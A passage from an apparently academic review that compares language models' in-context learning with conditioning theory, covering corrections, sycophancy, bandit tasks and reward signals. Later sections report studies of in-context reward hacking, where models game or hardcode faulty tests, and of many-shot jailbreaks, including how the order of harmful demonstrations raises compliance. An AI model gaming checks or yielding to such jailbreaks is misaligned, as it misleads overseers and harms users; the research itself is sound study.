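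The parallel with renewal is limited because a rat that returns to its first context still remembers extinction, whereas deleting the conversation removes the correction. The model's weights have not changed, so a learner following any of the rules would return to its original answer. The 42 right answers confirm that the correction existed only in the prompt, but they don't show that two associations were competing.

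A closer parallel keeps the correction in the prompt and changes what follows it. In a version with milder disagreement, Llama gave the right answer in 24 of 47 cases immediately after adopting the false one, and in 33 after five neutral exchanges. This looks like a partial return of the old answer, but it resembles spontaneous recovery as much as renewal, because the exchanges added distance as well as new subject matter. Qiao's small softmax networks showed renewal but no spontaneous recovery, and it would be useful to know whether language models do the same.

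Telling a model that an earlier correction was wrong does little to undo the correction's effect. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user argued for a wrong answer over several turns, then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of questions, for a total of 14 combinations. The models' behaviour returned to its original level in 2 of the 14 after the retraction, and in all 14 when the earlier turns were deleted.

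In five combinations with large effects, Shnaidman removed the user's arguments step by step but kept a final request to ignore them. With all the arguments, the probability of the wrong answer rose by 0.462 from its original level. The increase was 0.408 without the strongest argument, 0.278 without the two strongest, and 0.001 without any.

A delta learner would produce roughly this pattern. If each argument counts as a trial for the wrong answer and the final request as one trial against it, a learning rate of 0.3 gives 0.46, 0.36, 0.21 and 0 for three, two, one and no arguments. A learner that divides the number of arguments by the number of trials plus one gives 0.60, 0.50, 0.33 and 0, which also falls slowly at first. The experiment therefore shows that one retraction does not cancel several assertions, but it cannot show which learning rule the model follows. The saved turns also included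 the model's own wrong answers, which may have made it harder for the model to change back to the right one.

Deleting the conversation history is a poor general remedy because it also removes good corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy of asking the question again in new conversations whenever a model reversed its answer. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none, but it also reduced correct responses to genuine corrections from 163 in 200 to none.

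A proper test of renewal could have the user correct a price while discussing an invoice, then ask for the price while planning a budget. In the control conversation, the user would stay on the invoice for the same number of messages. A third version without any correction would measure general drift, which can be large. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate.

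### Valid and invalid corrections

A learner that responds only to surprise treats true and false corrections alike if they are equally unexpected, but the difference matters to users. Lee measured responses to both with an objection that gave no reason: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

When Qwen3-4B could write no more than 96 tokens before its final answer, it gave up 8.4 per cent of its right answers and repaired 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6 per cent and repaired 43.2 per cent, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. An objection improves accuracy when the model's initial accuracy is below:

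share of wrong answers repaired / (share repaired + share of right answers abandoned)

For the longer replies, this is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76 per cent. The model started at 66 per cent. A more accurate model has more right answers that it could change to wrong ones, so the same objection could lower its accuracy.

A pattern in the model's activations that predicted which wrong answers it would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but only when replies were short. The short replies are consistent with a single tendency to move away from whatever the user challenges, which a simple update rule could produce. In long replies, an objection seems to prompt the model to work through the question again.

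*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested how models respond to right and wrong answers from simulated colleagues. Four open models answered 2,500 questions, saw answers from six colleagues and then answered again. The models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers after seeing a mixed group, and 62.9 per cent when all six colleagues were wrong. They corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong answers after seeing a mixed group, and 51.5 per cent when all six were right.

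The gap between these increases, 47.3 and 18.8 points, probably overstates how much more readily models abandon right answers than repair wrong ones. The mixed group used for comparison already favoured the right answer, because three colleagues gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Six wrong votes therefore changed the evidence more than six right ones. Qu et al. add that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder. Qwen2.5-7B switched almost equally often in both directions, abandoning 95.5 per cent of its right answers under unanimous wrong advice and repairing 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones under unanimous right advice. The other three models abandoned right answers more readily than they repaired wrong ones.

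Models tested by Dutta and colleagues seem to have given a user's correction more weight than a reliable passage that contradicted it, although such evidence should help a model tell true corrections from false ones. The tests followed 115 cases in which a model had adopted a false answer. A true correction with no support led to 108 right answers, while a false correction accompanied by such a passage led to only 24.

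Shnaidman added trusted evidence after the user had stopped arguing. Accuracy reached 92.9 per cent, even though the earlier arguments stayed in the prompt, compared with 36.8 per cent after a simple request to start afresh. This result is a best case because the evidence came from the benchmark's own answers and was not presented alongside a new false claim.

### Social compliance as a rival explanation

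The main objection to treating a model's response to corrections as learning is that the model may only be agreeing with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. A sycophantic model could switch answers without any change in what it expects, and its response would depend on who made the claim and who will read the reply.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 respond when the same false claim is added to a question but attributed to different sources. The models changed their answers far more often when the claim was attributed to an expert, textbook or tool result than when it was presented as the user's belief. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that switched usually followed the source.

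The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is good evidence that the models weren't deliberately trying to please the user. It doesn't rule out that training made deference automatic, since a habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

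*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, also suggests that a tendency to agree with users does not fully explain how models respond to corrections. Plain false statements influenced the models more than statements of what the user believed. Expressions of strong conviction had the weakest effect on almost every model, although they should strongly influence a model that tends to agree with users.

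A claim still has some extra effect when it comes from the user. Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim was more persuasive from the user than from a neutral third party. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) also found in *BASIL* that models shifted more towards the user's opinion than towards someone else's on moral judgements and other questions without clear answers. But Dutta and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effects of social pressure and a bare assertion in any model after correcting for multiple tests.

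Some models may also treat a user's claim as an instruction. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added false equations to maths problems that models could otherwise solve. Accuracy for the largest Llama 3.2 model fell from 96 to 57 per cent. Telling the model to follow all the information it received lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 54 per cent, which suggests that it was already mostly following the false equations. Telling it to correct mistakes raised accuracy only to 69 per cent.

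Shapira and colleagues then looked for a common mechanism. In two open models, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, using only examples of deference to users to choose which ones. The models became less likely to give in to users, but also less likely to accept corrections from experts and tools, including correct ones. Deferring to users and accepting corrections from other sources therefore depend partly on the same weights.

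However, the altered models still learned arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt about as well as before. Conditioning experiments also mostly use arbitrary pairs of cues and outcomes. A model might follow one rule when it learns from a list of trials and use a partly separate process to decide whether to believe a claim. In that case, blocking with invented objects would be weak evidence about how the model handles a correction.

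### The same evidence from a user and a log

An experiment can separate the effect of evidence from the effect of the user by presenting the same fact in two forms. Suppose the model estimates that a parcel left on Tuesday. In one version the user writes that it left on Wednesday, and in the other a delivery log shows that date. The two messages should be similar in length and position, and the final question should be identical.

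A log is usually more reliable than a person's memory, so a stronger response to the log would not by itself be surprising. To control for this, the experimenter should give both sources the same record of accuracy, for example 18 correct dates out of 20. A third version, in which the user reports what the log contains, separates the effect of the information from the effect of how it reaches the model. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a tool result influenced most models nearly as much as the result itself.

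The label on a piece of text can itself affect whether a model corrects an error in it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), researchers took an error from a model's reasoning and presented the identical text under a different label. On logic problems, at least one new label led Llama 70B to correct the error in 29 of 30 tasks where it had previously let it stand. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also reports that models notice errors in outside text that they miss in their own. The parcel experiment therefore also needs a version with a neutral label.

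To make the results informative about the learning rule, the experimenter can also vary the model's initial confidence and include a source that is right only 20 per cent of the time. When only two dates are possible, such a source's claim for one date is evidence for the other.

| Explanation | User and log equally reliable | Source right 20 per cent of the time | High initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
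| Fixed-rate delta rule | Equal effects | Moves towards the claim | Largest fall in probability |
| Bayesian updating | Equal effects | Moves away from the claim | Small fall in probability |
| Social compliance | Larger effect from the user | Moves towards the user's claim | No definite prediction |

Every version needs both true and false claims, because otherwise a model that never changed its answer would seem to pass. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) makes this a formal requirement by defining a model as free from sycophancy only if its answer changes when the evidence changes and stays the same when only the pressure does.

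## How models learn from rewards given in the prompt

A reward scores what the model did but, unlike a correction, doesn't include the right answer, so the model has to work out what earned the score. Researchers have fitted the delta rule to language models' reactions to rewards, mostly using a gambling game called a bandit task.

### Bandit tasks in text

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between options that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, on a bandit task written as a prompt. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, listed what every earlier visit had paid, and asked which machine to play next. The researchers added each choice and its payout to the list, then asked again, for a total of 96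 visits.

Choices don't reveal a learning rate directly, so researchers estimate it with a formula in two parts. The delta rule gives each machine a value V and changes it by α(r − V) after a payout of r, where α is the learning rate. A choice rule then converts the values into probabilities:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

At β = 0 the choices are random, and at a high β the player almost always takes the machine with the higher value. The researchers find the α and β that best fit the recorded choices.

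They need a long record to do this. Suppose both machines start at 0.5 and A pays 1. A player with α = 0.3 and β = 15 then chooses A again with a probability of 90 per cent, and so does a player with α = 0.9 and β = 5. If A then pays nothing, the probability falls to 34 per cent for the slow learner and 12 per cent for the fast one.

### Larger updates after good outcomes

Each machine in Schubert and colleagues' game paid 50 cents on either 25 or 75 per cent of visits. Over 50 runs, a formula with separate learning rates for payouts above and below expectation fitted Claude's choices best. The rates were 0.87 and 0.10 respectively, so a win moved a machine's estimated value 87 per cent of the way to 50 cents, while a loss lowered it by only 10 per cent.

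Such a learner is too optimistic about every machine it keeps playing. If a machine pays with probability p, its average value settles at this share of the prize:

0.87p / (0.87p + 0.10(1 − p))

This is 74 per cent for a machine that pays a quarter of the time and 96 per cent for one that pays three quarters of the time. The learner still ranks the two correctly, but the gap between them is much too small.

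In another version of the game, the prompt also gave the payout that the machine Claude had not chosen would have produced. For that machine the pattern reversed, and Claude learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones. In both cases, Claude learned more from evidence that supported its choice than from evidence against it. A formula with two rates, one for each kind of evidence, fitted better than a formula with four.

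In the last version, some lines reported that "someone else" had played a machine. The asymmetry remained for Claude's own choices, with rates of 0.35 and 0.08, but a single rate was enough for the other player's results. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar difference between a model's own answers and those attributed to another model.

People show all three patterns, although their optimism about their own choices is weaker. Small transformers that Schubert and colleagues trained to win these games also developed the patterns, so the asymmetry may be a good strategy for such games. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process could have produced the fitted rates. A habit of repeating one's own choices could plausibly have done so. If a model plays a machine again after a loss simply because it played it before, the fit will make it look as if the model learned little from the loss.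 The habit would not apply to another player's choices, so it could also explain the result for those choices.

### Rigid choices in newer models

No replication with separate learning rates seems to exist for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), in which DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose between two planets in search of gold. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 choices.

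When both planets gave rewards 25 per cent of the time, the models nearly always started with Planet X and rarely changed their choice. With the least random sampling setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3 per cent of unrewarded choices, and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. In at least 90 per cent of these runs, the model chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time. Switching so rarely lost the models few rewards when one planet gave rewards 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. They then collected up to 74 rewards per run, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet.

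Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate, between 0.09 and 0.33, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the asymmetry. In almost every condition, β was 5, the highest value the fit allowed. Even at this value, the formula does not fully explain the rigidity. If a win counts as 1, a planet that pays a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25, and one the model has never visited has a value of 0. The model should then choose the first planet about 78 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 chose the same planet again after 97 per cent of failures. A habit of repeating choices would help explain the difference, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding one to the formula.

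The models in this study had to answer with a single token. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied reasoning models that used earlier results to search for good experimental conditions. These models seemed to replace most of their initial beliefs after the first results. Reasoning before each choice may therefore make models less rigid, although the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

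### Whether the score itself matters

A model may improve over a series of scored attempts without learning much from the scores, because the attempts are also examples it can copy. Two studies that removed or reversed the scores reached opposite conclusions.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested models on classification tasks with up to 150 labels. The prompt contained the model's own earlier answers, each marked right or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent on a set of banking queries with 77 labels. When the researchers removed or reversed the marks, models improved very little. Models learned best when the prompt included only their right answers. In the basic version of the method, also including wrong answers prevented effective learning.

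In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested models on programming problems and a text-based science game. Seeing scored attempts improved Qwen3.5-9B's later performance, but the improvement was almost as large when the scores were random, missing or reversed, with the best attempts scored lowest. The researchers then gave six models the same earlier attempts with different scores. True scores beat all three alternatives (random scores, reversed scores and no examples) in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. Ties counted against the true scores, so this figure probably understates their effect.

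The researchers also measured how often Qwen3.5-9B reproduced an earlier program. Without any examples, it wrote the worst program in the set 0.7 per cent of the time. This rose to 3.1 per cent with the examples but no scores, and was still 2.5 per cent with that program's true low score attached. Showing the model a failure made it more likely to repeat that failure, as with the failed tool calls in *Feedback That Backfires*, and contrary to the delta rule.

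The largest effect of a score was about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt, on a measure based on log probabilities. Position mattered more than scores did, and moving the best program to the end of the list raised its reproduction rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent.

Both studies found that models learn little from failures. Their findings about successes differ, perhaps because they used different tasks. A model may have no way to learn which of 77 labels fits a banking query except from the marks, whereas a capable model can often judge a program by reading it. In the method that worked best for Monea and colleagues, a program also removed the failures before the model saw them, so the model did not have to interpret low scores. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, which might make better use of the scores.

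### Temporal-difference error

A slot machine pays at once, but in many tasks the reward comes several steps after the decision that earned it. Temporal-difference error extends prediction error to these cases:

δ = r + γ max Q(next state, next action) − Q(current state, action)

Q is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from an action. The learner takes the best estimate in the next state and multiplies it by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the learner's estimate for opening the door was 0, the error is 9, so the learner raises that estimate before any points arrive. A learner that corrects its estimates this way is called a Q-learner. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the rule reduces to the delta rule.

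*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) looked for this error inside Llama 3 70B. In the main task, the model chose left or right twice per round. The first choice gave no reward but determined which rewards were available for the second. The 70B model often found the best pair of choices within 30 rounds, while the smaller 8B version stayed close to chance.

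Demircan and colleagues compared three explanations of the choices, using a score where lower is better. A Q-learner scored 2,729, a learner that considered only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a rule that repeated frequent choices scored 5,745, which is worse than chance. Repetition alone therefore explains the choices poorly, but the researchers suggest that a Q-learner with some tendency to repeat its choices might fit better than the plain Q-learner.

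They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's temporal-difference error, so it accounted for about a third of the error's variance. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and its choices became less like a Q-learner's. Its choices did not become less like a Q-learner's when they instead switched off the feature in that block that correlated least with the error. A stricter control would switch off a feature that matters to the task but is unrelated to the error.

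Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learner in a five-by-five grid, more accurately when the prompt gave the true rewards instead of random ones. Switching off four error-related features reduced its accuracy, while switching off control features barely reduced it. In the other task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points and predicted the next point. Perfect knowledge of the network would give an accuracy of about 25 per cent. Llama's accuracy was 24.3 per cent, and switching off one feature reduced it to 18.9 per cent.

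These interventions are stronger evidence for an internal error signal than the steering vectors in the verb-bias study, because removing the signal impaired learning. However, the researchers trained the autoencoders separately for each task and tested only one large model. They also did not identify the circuit that produces the error signal or uses it to change an estimate.

### Learning from rewards without stored values

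A transformer can also learn from rewards without this kind of error correction. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer on many small navigation tasks. Each task supplied a record of exploration in an unfamiliar grid or branching maze, including where the reward was, and the model had to choose the best move from a given location. In new grids, it performed almost optimally after one encounter with the reward. Q-learners trained on the same records did worse.

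Fang and Rajan tested whether the transformer used either of two standard strategies. A model-free learner, such as a Q-learner, stores a value for each location or action and follows the higher values. In the mazes, they could recover reliable values from the transformer's activations only within two or three steps of the reward, too few to guide a longer journey. A model-based learner plans a route, so it needs information about the places along the way. But the transformer still chose correctly when they stopped it from looking up those places at the moment of decision.

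The transformer did much of its computation while reading the prompt. In the grids, it gradually arranged the recorded locations into a map, then calculated the direction from its current location to the reward. This let it take shortcuts through unexplored places. In the mazes, it marked the stored steps on the path from the entrance to the reward. To choose a move, it checked whether its current location appeared in a marked step. If not, it went back towards the entrance.

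This result is compatible with the findings on Llama, because Fang and Rajan trained their network to predict the best move in a narrow family of tasks, and such a network can learn shortcuts that suit only those tasks. But the result does show that success at learning from rewards is not evidence of a temporal-difference error. A learner that stores processed memories can also react to a new reward in ways that a simple delta learner cannot, for example by choosing correctly in a place it has never visited.

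### Signals of progress in newer models

Researchers have also found signals related to reward inside models as they work on a problem. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) estimated the chance of success after each paragraph of a model's reasoning by having the model finish the answer many times from that point. They treated the change in this chance as a prediction error, so a paragraph that raises it from 30 to 80 per cent has an error of 0.5. A small set of neurons carried information about these errors, and activity in another set predicted whether the final answer would be right.

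Setting 1 per cent of the second set of neurons to zero in one layer of a 7B Qwen model reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers. Removing random neurons barely changed its accuracy. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The errors also concern the model's own reasoning, so they do not show how it responds to scores in a prompt.

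*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used scores in the prompt. In 300 conversations, a model rewrote paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. The researchers gave these conversations to Qwen3-8B. For a paragraph written after the writing model had discovered the rule, they averaged Qwen's activations before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule, then subtracted the first average from the second. The resulting direction in the activations also distinguished these two parts of a paragraph for rules that were not used to construct the direction.

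On maths problems, pushing the activations along this direction made Qwen more confident and less likely to reconsider its approach, while pushing the other way made it reconsider more often. The direction therefore seems to represent how well things are going, which is closer to an expectation than to an error. A test for error correction would check whether an unexpected +1 changes Qwen's later expectation more than an expected +1 does.

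Jiang and colleagues also trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When they later told a model to use its preferred word in a program's names, it wrote fewer comments, as if the word had made it more confident in its code. Rewarding the word had affected an unrelated task, but the training changed the model's weights, so rewards in a prompt might not have the same effect.

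### Which part of a reply gets the credit

A score applies to a whole reply, even if the reply is both correct and flattering. Blocking suggests how a model might divide the credit between the two features. Suppose a prompt shows eight correct replies without flattery, then eight correct replies that also flatter the user, and each reply earns 1 point. By the earlier blocking calculation, a delta learner with a learning rate of 0.3 gives flattery a strength of 0.03, compared with 0.50 if the prompt had left out the first eight replies. A contiguity learner gives flattery full credit in both cases.

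Flattery gains more value if flattering replies earn extra points. If they earn 1.5 points, the first produces a prediction error of 0.56, and flattery and correctness share the gain. After eight such replies, each has gained 0.28. The delta learner then predicts 1.22 points for a plain, correct reply, which is too high, and credits flattery with only about half of the bonus. More plain replies with a score of 1 would correct the prediction for plain replies, but flattery's value would stay too low because the delta rule does not update absent cues.

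These results are derived from the rules by algebra and are only predictions about language models. To test them, an experimenter could ask a model to predict the score of a flattering but wrong reply. In the control prompt, the first eight points would be for something unrelated, such as a correctly formatted date. Asking for a predicted score is safer than counting how often the model flatters the user, because Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that a model may copy the flattering replies regardless of their scores.

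Agreement with users is also poor evidence that rewards have reinforced flattery. Shapira and colleagues argue that models agree with a user's false claim because they give too much weight to positions stated in the prompt. A model could do this without having learned that agreement is rewarded.

Existing work on credit assignment tries to find the step that led to success or failure, which is a different problem. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trained a model to estimate how likely an attempt was to succeed at each point in it. The model could also read up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each marked 0 or 1. Its estimates were better with these attempts than with the correct solution, and they improved as the number of attempts grew. The reported trend implies that each doubling of that number reduced the error by about 10 per cent.

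*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) used in-context learning to turn occasional feedback into a signal for each action, then used that signal for training. On simple instruction-following tasks, this method needed much less experience than standard reinforcement learning. Models can therefore use scored attempts to identify useful steps, at least with suitable training. Neither study added a redundant feature to behaviour that already earned a reward, so neither tested for blocking.

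### Reward gaming driven by feedback

A model may learn to earn points without doing the intended task, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that this can happen within a prompt. They showed OpenAI models their scores and asked them to reflect before trying again. The models then gamed the tasks more often than in single attempts, although their weights had not changed.

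Gaming was the only way to get a high score in these tasks, so the results do not show how often it would happen when honest work could also score well. The written reflections also make the learning rule hard to identify, since a model can reason explicitly about what the scoring rewards. These reflections may explain why feedback had a large effect here but little effect in the study by Kwon and colleagues. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with written summaries of what had gone wrong, the model stopped copying the failures.

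Faulty feedback can have a similar effect when a model is trying to do the task properly. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gave models programming problems with the expected outputs of two test cases swapped. A correct program therefore failed both tests. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program.

All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over successive revisions. They sometimes abandoned a correct program to satisfy a faulty test. Most often, they reinterpreted the problem so that the faulty test seemed to make sense. Writing the expected output directly into the program was less common in most models.

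GPT-5 tended to follow the latest feedback, often reversing a bad change when the next test was correct. A delta learner with a high learning rate would behave similarly, but so would a model that treated each failed test as an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often added new errors to old ones, and its accuracy kept falling.

Training on examples with faulty tests made models more resistant to reward hacking. In one version of Qwen3 8B, Chen and colleagues counted 855 cases of reward hacking without this training and 85 with it. After eight revisions, the trained model's accuracy was 50.5 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent without the training. But its score fell slightly on a separate set of problems with correct tests, possibly because it had become slower to accept valid feedback.

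## How models respond to misleading or hostile examples

Faulty tests and scores can mislead a model by accident, but people can also put bad examples in a prompt on purpose. In many-shot jailbreaking, a prompt shows an assistant repeatedly doing something that the model's safety training discourages, until the model does it too. For a learning rule, this resembles an honest prompt that contains a few wrong labels. In both cases, the effect depends on the number of bad examples and may depend on their position in the prompt.

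### Sixteen good examples and four bad ones

Suppose a prompt contains twenty examples of the same cue, sixteen with the right outcome and four with a wrong one. A delta learner with a learning rate of 0.3 multiplies the weight of all earlier examples by 0.7 each time it sees a new one. If the four bad examples come last, their combined weight is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, so the learner mostly expects the wrong outcome. If they come first, the sixteen good examples reduce that weight to 0.76 × 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.003. A learner that averages all the examples gives the bad ones a weight of 0.20 in either order.

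The two rules also have different implications for corrective examples. Under the delta rule, they should go at the end, and a few are enough. Two good examples bring the weight of the bad ones below 0.5, whether there were four bad examples or four hundred. Under averaging, position doesn't matter, and it takes a hundred good examples to bring the weight of a hundred bad ones down to 0.5.

### Order effects in language models

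Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested the effect of the order of examples in four models. The prompt contained 32 exchanges in which an assistant answered a harmful request and 32 in which it answered an ordinary one, followed by a new harmful request. Three of the models complied most often when the harmful exchanges came last. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Order made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely complied.

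Harmful exchanges in the middle had about the same effect as those at the start. This fits the delta rule, which gives them almost no weight in either place. But when Dai and Patel kept the harmful exchanges at the end and added more ordinary ones before them, compliance fell in Llama and Gemma, as averaging predicts. Under the delta rule, the added exchanges should have made no difference, because eight harmful exchanges at the end have a weight of 0.94 whatever came earlier. Recent examples therefore seem to influence these two models more, but the whole set still has an effect.

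The ordinary exchanges also never showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, so they were not true corrections. A delta learner that represented ordinary and harmful requests separately would learn nothing about one from the other, so it would show no order effect here.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one true correction to prompts with 32 bad examples and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer. The correction was a harmful request followed by a refusal.

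| Position of the good example | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Start | 58.0% |
| Middle of the bad examples | 42.5% |
| End, after the final request | 4.2% |

Neither rule explains the result when the good example is in the middle. The delta rule gives it a weight of 0.001 there, and averaging gives it 0.03, yet harmful answers fell by 21 points. The good example is a refusal, which is consistent with the model's safety training, so it may influence the model more than a bad example does.

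In the last row, the order changed, but the good example also came between the request and the model's reply. The model could still answer ordinary questions with the example there, and its score on a set of school maths problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence as a kind of gradient descent inside the model. But their main formula adds up the effects of the examples without regard to order, so it does not explain why position matters so much.

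In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a possible source of order effects inside three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They stored the type of each example sentence with its label. To label a new sentence, they looked up the labels of the examples that matched it. The researchers found no step that resembled fitting a rule.

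The attention heads that look up the labels favour recent examples, while other heads make the most recent label less likely. With twelve examples, these effects cancel out on average. When Gao and Gao switched off the opposing heads, the model favoured whichever label came last. On half of the individual prompts, reordering the examples still changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7.

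Even without the opposing heads, the lookup heads weight recent examples much less heavily than the delta rule implies. Other things being equal, they give the last of twelve examples about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, while a delta learner with a rate of 0.3 gives it about 50 times as much weight. If the ratio of 2.3 held across the earlier list of twenty, the four bad examples would get 28 per cent of the attention when placed at the end and 14 per cent when placed at the start.

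Order may matter most when the task is new to the model. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports that the preference for recent examples was 43 per cent stronger when the model had little prior knowledge of the task. Experiments with invented labels could therefore overstate how much order matters in familiar tasks.

### Wrong examples among right ones

A single wrong example can make a model much less accurate. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models up to eight examples of a hidden rule, such as addition, and corrupted one of them. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, depending partly on which example was wrong. When Qwen3-4B changed from a right answer to a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81 per cent of the time.

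A learner that always chose the best-supported rule would ignore one bad example in eight, because averaging gives that example a weight of 0.125 and the delta rule gives it at most 0.30. But a learner that chose rules in proportion to their weights would lose 12.5 points under averaging, which is not far from the average loss in the experiment.

Wrong labels do more harm when they agree with each other. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that giving all the mislabeled examples the same wrong answer lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than spreading them over several wrong answers. Counting labels helps explain this, since four mislabeled examples outnumber three correct ones if they share an answer, but the correct answer leads three to one if the four all have different answers. A simple formula that added the model's initial preference for each answer to a count of similar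 examples accounted for about half of the effect.

In the most extreme case, every example has the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that accuracy then fell to 12 per cent or less in models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the examples were instead labelled with five arbitrary words, such as "vex" and "orb", the models gave those words between 42 and 67 per cent of the probability and the sensible answer, "dog", less than 0.2 per cent. The paper treats this as evidence against Bayesian learning, since such labels carry no information about the right category. However, a Bayesian learner could reasonably conclude that the next label will come from the same list.

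### How influence grows with the number of examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for how examples bring out a behaviour that training has suppressed. Their model weighs the suppressed behaviour against the usual one:

odds after n examples = initial odds × (P₊/P₋)^(Kn)

P₊ is the probability of seeing such an example if the suppressed behaviour applies, P₋ is the probability if the usual behaviour applies, and K measures how much the model learns from each example. If P₊ is three times P₋ and K is 1, a suppressed behaviour that starts with a probability of 1 per cent becomes the more likely one after five examples. If safety training lowers the starting probability to 0.1 per cent, this takes seven examples. Making the behaviour ten times less likely at the start therefore delays the change by only about two examples.

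Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version trained to follow instructions was less likely to show unsafe behaviour at first, but enough examples still produced it. Four curves, three of them with no Bayesian basis, fitted the behaviour of seven language models about equally well, so the researchers do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

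Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed a more specific formula. They asked models whether they would say certain statements, after up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a particular persona, such as a narcissist. The formula for the log odds of an answer that matches the persona after N examples is:

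log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting point, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples add less than earlier ones. The probability is 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)), which follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve when plotted against N^(1−α). The persona becomes more likely than not when N passes (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The next table uses b = −8, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, which puts the crossover at 16 examples. Both delta learners have a learning rate of 0.042, chosen so that they also cross at 16 examples. The first responds with a probability equal to its associative strength, V. The second converts V into a probability with a steep choice rule, 1/(1 + exp(−10(V − 0.5))), similar to the one in the bandit studies.

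| Examples | Belief formula | Delta rule | Delta rule with a steep choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

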